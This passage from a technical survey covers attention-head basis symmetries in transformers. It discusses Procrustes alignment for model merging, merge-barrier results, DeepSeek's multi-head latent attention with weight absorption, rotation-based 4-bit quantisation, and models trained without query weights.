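The best rotation in step 1 depends on how the heads and neurons are paired, so Theus and colleagues repeat the matching, which converged after about five rounds in their vision transformers. They omit step 4 because they describe each head by its two products. They do not specify whether the blended model averages the stored factors, which produces cross terms, or the products, which could double the rank.

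If step 4 allows only rotations and reflections, it is a Procrustes problem, named after the robber in Greek myth who made his guests fit his bed. For queries and keys, the task is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

||Q_A − R Q_B||_F² + ||K_A − R K_B||_F².

1. Expand the squares. R preserves the norms of Q_B and K_B, so only the terms that mix the two heads depend on R.
2. Those terms are smallest when trace(R^T S) is largest, where S = Q_A Q_B^T + K_A K_B^T is a d_head by d_head matrix.
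3. Decompose S = U D V^T. The trace becomes the sum of the singular values in D, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of U^T R V.
4. U^T R V is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when U^T R V is the identity, which gives R = U V^T.

For the negated copy, S is minus the sum of two Gram matrices, so the formula gives R = −I, and applying it restores the original head. The same formula works for values and outputs, with S = W_V,A W_V,B^T + W_O,A^T W_O,B.

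Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, prove this solution with biases included, then add a single scale for each pair of factors. If weight decay has balanced each head's factors, only rotations and reflections remain free, so rotations may be nearly enough.

No such formula exists for a general invertible M, because the keys change by M and the queries by its inverse transpose. Tran and colleagues start from the Procrustes solution and improve it by gradient descent. For rotary heads, M can contain only one angle and one scale per plane, so the problem splits into d_head/2 smaller problems, each solved by searching over a single number.

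The pairing step compares rotary heads by W_Q^T W_K, even though that matrix gives their attention scores only at relative distance zero. It still worked well. In layers with four heads, which have 24 possible orders, the order it chose ranked between second and fifth on average, with or without RoPE.

### Barriers before and after alignment

Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers and GPT-2-style models from different random starts. Besides matching the models by their weights alone, they tried learned matching, which uses gradient descent to adjust the alignment so that blends near the midpoint have lower loss. No adjustment changes the function that either endpoint model computes.

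*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended this to public models with up to 7 billion parameters. Li and Shen also learned changes of basis inside heads and transformed both models instead of one. They proved that transforming both models adds no new alignments, so any benefit comes from easier optimisation. For Pythia-160M, transforming both lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

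| Study | Models and data | No alignment | Weights only | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theus and colleagues | 6-layer vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Theus and colleagues | 6-layer vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Theus and colleagues | 6-layer GPT-2 type, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Li and Shen | ViT-Base, ImageNet | 6.57 | 6.50 | 0.82 |
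| Li and Shen | Pythia-160M, WikiText | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Li and Shen | Pythia-1B, WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Li and Shen | Pythia-6.9B, WikiText | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| Li and Shen | OLMo-7B, WikiText | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Matching by weights alone removed most of the barrier in the small models but almost none of it in the larger ones, where nearly all of the reduction came from learned matching. It had many free parameters to adjust, since a rotation of Pythia-6.9B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream has 8.4 million.

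Li and Shen also understate their language-model barriers by training the alignment on WikiText and measuring the barrier on held-out WikiText. This training can adapt the blends to that text but not the endpoints. A blend with 10% of the second Pythia-6.9B model had a perplexity of 9.7, below the endpoints' 13.2 and 13.0. The loss rises by 0.48 from that blend to the midpoint, compared with the reported barrier of 0.18.

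Tests on other tasks show more damage. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the unaligned blend 35.5% and the aligned blend 64.4%. On the easier part of ARC, another science test, they scored 56.7%, 29.1% and 37.2%, respectively.

Tran and colleagues' results for whole models were less encouraging. When they re-initialised and retrained all the attention and MLP layers, they found linear connectivity on small datasets but not on ImageNet, WikiText-103 or two other large text collections. Their matching covers heads and neurons but not rotations of the residual stream, so a better alignment might have given a lower barrier.

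### Which part of the alignment matters

In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues isolated the heads by replacing the first attention layer of a trained six-layer model with random weights and retraining only that layer. They did this several times, which gave models that differed only in that layer and shared the same residual stream basis. For the models without RoPE, the table gives the barrier left after each stage of alignment, as a percentage of the barrier before alignment.

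| Dataset | Heads reordered | Rotation inside heads added | General invertible map added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 78.3% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 74.6% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 91.4% | 15.7% | 10.3% |
| DBPedia articles | 61.8% | 10.9% | 7.1% |

Reordering the heads removed between 9% and 38% of the barrier, and rotating their bases removed another 51 to 76 percentage points. Stretching the bases as well removed at most 5 more points. Results with RoPE were similar. The contributions aren't fully separable, since a rotation can do little to align two heads that perform different functions.

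In whole models, the residual stream matters more. When Theus and colleagues allowed learned matching only to reorder the residual coordinates, the barrier was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 1.58 for the GPT-2 models. Allowing it to rotate them lowered the barriers to 0.00 and 0.41. Learning barely changed the pairings of heads and neurons that weight matching had set, and mainly refined the residual rotation.

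Li and Shen tested the contribution of the heads by turning off the learned changes of basis inside them.

| Learned changes inside heads | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Both QK and OV | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| OV only | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| QK only | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 1.48 | 0.37 |

Without any of these changes, the method still achieved 89% of the total reduction for ViT-Base and 97% for Pythia-160M. These figures may understate the importance of head bases. Li and Shen's best setup builds the weight-matching solution into the models before learning starts, so the runs without learned changes may have kept an initial alignment inside the heads. Pythia's rotary encoding also restricts the changes available to queries and keys, which may explain why those changes made no difference in that model. Neither study isolates the effect of reordering MLP neurons.

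Aligning heads alone helps little when the rest of the model doesn't match. When Zhang and colleagues aligned only the heads of two trained vision transformers before averaging them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the level of guessing among ten classes. Alignment barely changed the scores of averaged RoBERTa models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, as expected if their bases already agreed. DeBERTa models improved more, with the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rising from 10.8 to 23.3 on a test of recognising names in unfamiliar data.

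### Whether separately trained models learn the same heads

If two models had the same heads and neurons up to a change of basis, a perfect alignment would make their weights identical and the barrier zero. So if a barrier remains, either the models differ by more than a change of basis or the alignment is imperfect. Tran and colleagues note that no general method can certify that an alignment is the best possible, so we can't tell from a failed search which explanation is right.

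Models could also learn the same kinds of heads in different places. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token appear after about 1,000 training steps in Pythia models with different random seeds, but their positions in the network vary. The alignment methods above pair heads only within the same layer. If one model has its previous-token head in layer 2 and the other has it in layer 4, averaging blends each with an unrelated head, so the barrier can be high even though both models learned the same mechanism.

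Two heads in one model may also share a function that a single head performs in the other. Theus and colleagues tried "soft" pairings, which can match one head or neuron with several in the other model. These often improved the blended model, but the model that had been aligned no longer computed exactly its original function.

Two transformers can also have a low barrier without having identical heads, because learned matching selects for blends that perform well, and a blend can perform well even if its sources have different QK and OV matrices. The zero barriers in small vision transformers are good evidence that their weights are compatible after alignment. The gap on SciQ suggests that the larger models still differ in important ways, or that their alignment is far from complete.

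Comparing the heads would address the question more directly. Researchers could do this by using the costs from step 2 to check whether matched heads are much closer than unmatched ones. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) avoids alignment by running models trained from different seeds on the same text and comparing their attention score matrices. These matrices have one row and one column per token, so their entries correspond across models whatever basis each head or residual stream uses.

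## Using the freedom of basis to run models more cheaply

Software that runs a single trained model can use any factors that have the right product. This freedom is a nuisance when averaging two models' weights, but it is useful here because some factors need less memory, some need less arithmetic, and some lose less accuracy to rounding.

### One cached vector for all heads

To generate each new token, a language model reads the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 128 heads per layer. With ordinary keys and values of 128 numbers each, every layer would store 32,768 numbers per token. With multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced earlier that year in DeepSeek-V2, each layer stores 576.

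*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that uses one matrix, D, to compress the residual vector y from 7,168 numbers to 512. The model then rescales the result to a standard length to get the latent vector c. Each head has two 128 by 512 matrices, U_K and U_V, and computes its key as U_K c and its value as U_V c.

In practice the software never has to rebuild them when generating text. Leaving position aside for now, the score is

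q^T (U_K c) = (U_K^T q)^T c,

so U_K can act on the one new query instead of on every cached latent. On the output side, with softmax weights a_j,

W_O (a_1 U_V c_1 + a_2 U_V c_2 + ...) = W_O U_V (a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + ...).

Engineers call this weight absorption because it multiplies the key-rebuilding matrix into the query weights and the value-rebuilding matrix into the output weights. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes the computation for a new token in three steps.

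1. Multiply each head's query by U_K^T, which lengthens it from 128 numbers to 512.
2. Compare the result with the cached latents, apply softmax, and average the latents themselves.
3. Multiply each head's average by U_V, then by W_O.

Absorption changes where we split a head's QK matrix, which is W_Q^T U_K D if we ignore the rescaling of c. Without absorption, the split comes before U_K, and each head has its own short keys. Absorption moves the split after U_K, which makes the keys longer but the same for every head, so the cache needs only one copy. This isn't a change of head basis, because U_K is not square.

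The saving comes with a restriction on what the model can learn. Each head's QK and OV matrices can still have rank 128, but all 128 heads must compute their keys and values from the same 512 dimensions of the residual stream.

### A separate part for position

Rotary encoding prevents direct use of the first equation because it inserts a rotation R(t) between the query and U_K, where t is the distance from the query to the cached token. The score becomes q^T R(t) U_K c, so the vector to compare with the latent is U_K^T R(t)^T q, which differs for every cached token. Computing this vector takes 65,536 multiplications per head for each cached token, as many as rebuilding the key.

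DeepSeek therefore left the 128 rebuilt coordinates unrotated and added 64 rotated ones. Each head computes an extra rotary query of 64 numbers. All the heads share a single rotary key, which is computed directly from y and cached beside the latent, bringing the total to 576 numbers. The model adds the rotated and unrotated dot products and divides by √192. In the unrotated part, each head's queries and keys also have the full freedom of basis that rotary encoding takes away.

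Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, find it surprising that DeepSeek reported better results for MLA than for standard attention, given the compression. They suspect the separate rotary part is responsible, but note that DeepSeek published no experiment that isolates it. Keeping the rotary part separate may help because it leaves the head's other coordinates unrotated. A head with unrotated coordinates can score a token the same at any distance, which a purely rotary head can't do over unlimited text.

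*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's cache size as 70 KB per token, compared with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. For a text of 131,072 tokens, that is 9.2 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 67.6 GB for Llama. Part of the gap is because Llama has 126 layers and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. Per layer, Qwen and Llama each store 3.6 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

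### When multiplying factors together saves work

Absorption greatly reduces arithmetic in some situations and increases it in others. The table shows the work one DeepSeek-V3 layer does for each earlier token that a new token attends to. The first and last rows use the formulas in *TyphoonMLA* (Yüzügüler, Çelik and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Numbers read from the cache | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
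| Store full keys and values | 40,960 | 40,960 |
| Store latents, rebuild keys and values each time | 576 | 16.8 million |
| Store latents, absorb U_K and U_V | 576 | 139,264 |

The absorbed method also uses 16.8 million multiplications per new token, regardless of cache size, to apply U_K^T to the queries and U_V to the averages. With 10,000 tokens in the cache, it uses 1.4 billion multiplications in total, while rebuilding everything would take 168 billion.

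Storing full keys and values takes less arithmetic than absorption, because the vectors being compared have 192 numbers instead of 576. But it requires reading 71 times as much data from memory, and reading memory is usually the slower part of generating text.

When a model reads a prompt, absorption takes more computation than rebuilding the keys and values, whatever the prompt's length. The model processes all the tokens together, so it can rebuild each key and value once and use them for every later query. Rebuilding takes 16.8 million multiplications per token, the same as the fixed part of absorption, but each comparison afterwards takes 3.4 times as many multiplications with absorption. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the preceding model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, used the unabsorbed form for training and reading prompts, and the absorbed form for generating text.

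Yüzügüler and colleagues combine the two forms for a common intermediate case, in which many users' requests begin with the same long instructions. One read of the shared keys and values serves every request in the batch, so their larger size matters less. The method stores full keys and values for the shared part and latents for the rest. It computes attention over each part separately and combines the results using the two softmax denominators. By their estimate for Huawei's Ascend chip, the method helps above about 61 simultaneous requests. On GPUs, the method made attention up to 3.24 times faster and raised the output of the whole system by up to 1.48 times, while using 3% more memory.

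DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its queries, to 1,536 numbers, and each head has a 128 by 1,536 matrix U_Q that expands them. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that software can merge U_Q and U_K into one matrix when running the model. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, the merged matrix would have 1,536 × 512 = 786,432 entries per head, three times as many as U_Q and U_K have together. The merged matrix would be smaller only if d_head were above 384.

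Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, compared loading this merged matrix from memory with recomputing it on the chip at every step. In their simulations of one request at a time, recomputing was faster on most hardware because it loads fewer weights. They also state that recomputing takes the fewest operations of any multiplication order, but with their own dimensions it takes about 100 million multiplications per head. Applying U_Q to the compressed query and then U_K^T to the result takes 262,144 multiplications, loads the same weights as recomputing, and never forms the merged matrix.

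MLA has spread beyond DeepSeek. *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi-K2.6, Kimi-K3 and LongCat-Flash among the models that use it in some or all of their attention layers. Kimi-K3 keeps the two-part layout but applies no position encoding to either part.

DeepSeek has since changed direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention that also merges cache entries from different tokens, so the cache holds fewer entries than there are tokens. At a context of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs a cache 10% the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a newer version of this attention in all but its first two layers. Unlike absorption, merging entries changes what the model computes, so the model has to learn to use merged entries during training.

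### Rotating values before rounding them

Quantisation saves memory by storing weights, activations or both in fewer bits, often four instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. A common method spaces these values evenly, just far enough apart to cover the largest entry in a group, so one extreme entry makes the rounding coarser for the rest of the group.

Rotating a value vector before rounding it can reduce the rounding error. For example, if the step is a seventh of the largest coordinate, the vector (7, 0.4) has a step of 1 and rounds to (7, 0), an error of 0.4. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about (4.67, 5.23), which lowers the step to 0.75 and the error to 0.18. Rotating back doesn't change the size of the error. In a head with 128 dimensions, the best rotation can shrink a lone extreme coordinate by a factor of √128, or about 11. But all tokens have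 to share one rotation, so few will get the full benefit.

The rotation adds no overhead when the model runs, because W_V and W_O can store it as a change of head basis. Rewriting the weights does alter gradient-based importance scores, as the pruning audit showed. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) learns the rotation during a short period of further training, with an added penalty that approximates the largest coordinate of the rotated values. Training adjusts the rotation using only this penalty and the weights using only the ordinary language-modelling loss.

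The method, GaugeQuant, also rotates the vector inside each MLP. The non-linear function blocks half of that change of basis, so the model has to do this rotation as it runs, which made the MLPs 3.2% to 5.1% slower. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. The middle column is a control with the same further training but no rotations.

| Model and precision | Original | Further training only | GaugeQuant |
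|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, no quantisation | 9.24 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 4-bit weights | 25.62 | 27.69 | 16.76 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 4-bit weights and activations | 187.8 | 199.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, no quantisation | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit weights | 11.16 | 13.22 | 5.45 |
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit weights and activations | 8.22 | 9.25 | 6.73 |

The first and fourth rows confirm that the rotations don't change the function, and the others show that rounding can affect equivalent weights very differently. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens. Oddly, the original Llama model did better with 4-bit activations than with full-precision ones, and they did not investigate why. On five reasoning tests with 4-bit weights and activations, GaugeQuant raised Qwen's average accuracy from 39.95%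 to 42.25% compared with the control, but lowered Llama's from 60.86% to 59.40%. The experiments don't separate the effects of the value and MLP rotations.

GaugeQuant leaves queries and keys in their original basis. Rotary encoding allows them only one rotation angle per plane, or 64 angles for a head in Llama 2, while a free rotation of the head's values has 8,128 parameters. Bento and Seabra judge 64 angles too few to matter. Rotating a plane can shrink a single extreme coordinate by at most a factor of √2, which supports their judgment. However, they consider only rotations, not the free scale of each plane that FPTQuant uses.

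They justify using rotations rather than any invertible matrix by proving that only rotations and reflections leave weight decay unchanged. This reason seems weak for their method, which merges the rotations into the weights only after training, when weight decay no longer applies. Rounding error is a better reason. If N shrinks the values along some direction, W_O has to stretch them back, which also amplifies the rounding error in that direction.

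Another way to handle extreme values is to keep the basis and store the difficult coordinates more precisely. Ni and colleagues did this for MLA, where rounding the cache to 4 bits does disproportionate damage in the 64 coordinates of the rotary key. They give only those coordinates a second 4-bit number, which records the rounding error of the first. Both versions in the table below also do the attention arithmetic in 4 bits.

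| Average score on nine tests | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit cache | 59.80 | 80.27 |
| Plain 4-bit cache | 54.09 | 63.79 |
| 4-bit cache with corrections | 59.82 | 80.28 |

The corrected cache is about a third the size of the 16-bit one. Absorption makes this rounding harder because the latent serves as both key and value. The software sums its numbers across coordinates when using it as a key and across tokens when using it as a value. Ni and colleagues let each block of 16 tokens by 16 coordinates share a scale, so that the same stored numbers work for both sums.

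### Removing the query matrix

Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is probably all you need*, ask whether a transformer needs query weights. A model with one head as wide as the residual stream doesn't, because W_Q is then square and normally invertible. Choosing M = W_Q^T turns the query matrix into the identity and the key matrix into W_Q^T W_K, so the query is the residual vector itself.

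With several heads, changing the basis inside each head usually can't turn the stacked query matrix into the identity. In a GPT-2 small layer, stacking the 12 query matrices gives a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but the 12 choices of M have only 49,152 free numbers between them. If the stacked matrix were the identity, the first head's query would be the first 64 residual coordinates, the second head's the next 64, and so on. But a change of head basis doesn't change the subspace that each head's queries depend on, and that subspace will almost never be the required one.

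Karbevski and Mijoski therefore change the basis of the residual stream. They replace every residual vector x with Qx, where Q is the stacked query matrix, so the queries become coordinates of the stream. Everything that reads from the stream absorbs Q^-1, so W_K becomes W_K Q^-1, and everything that writes to it absorbs Q. Each head's queries and keys stay exactly the same, so the attention scores don't change, even with rotary encoding.

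The whole network shares one residual stream, so this removes the query matrix of only one layer. The next layer has a different Q and would need a different basis. The obstacle is the skip connection, which adds each MLP's input to its output and so forces both to use the same basis. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that all the query matrices can go in two special cases:

- The MLPs have no skip connections, so each MLP's second matrix can write in the basis that the next layer needs.
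- All layers share the same weights, so one basis suits every layer.

The one-layer result and both of these cases assume that Q is invertible and that the network has no normalisation. GPT-2's normalisation permits only rotations of the stream. None of the proofs covers an ordinary GPT-2, which has separate weights in each layer, all its skip connections, and normalisation. Fixing all its query matrices to the identity reduces the set of functions it can represent, and only training can show whether this raises the loss.

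They trained five GPT-2-style models on about 29.5 billion tokens of web text. The parameter counts leave out the embeddings.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.95 million | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller MLPs | 77.88 million | 2.955 |
| Standard, narrower residual stream | 79.73 million | 2.956 |
| No query weights | 77.88 million | 2.944 |
| No query weights, larger MLPs | 84.95 million | 2.929 |

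Removing the query weights cut the number of attention weights by a quarter without increasing the loss, while similar cuts elsewhere increased it slightly. Adding the same number of weights to the MLPs produced the best of the five models.

The differences are at most about 1% and come from single runs with different learning rates. The models without query weights trained at peak rates 2.7 to 3.7 times higher than those of the standard models, which kept the usual GPT-2 setting. The reduced models also halved their attention scores, because the scores would otherwise have varied too much before training. Karbevski and Mijoski argue that higher rates suit these models because their scores depend on one learned matrix instead of a product of two. That is plausible, but a fair comparison would tune the standard models as carefully as the reduced ones. The results show that small language models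 can do well without query weights, but they are weaker evidence that the weights contribute nothing.

Absorption and value rotations are better justified because they preserve each head's matrix products and can be applied to a trained model. Their results still depend on the task and the hardware, even though the model's function stays the same. Processing a prompt and generating the reply call for different factors, and a change of basis that makes no difference at 16-bit precision can matter a great deal at 4-bit.
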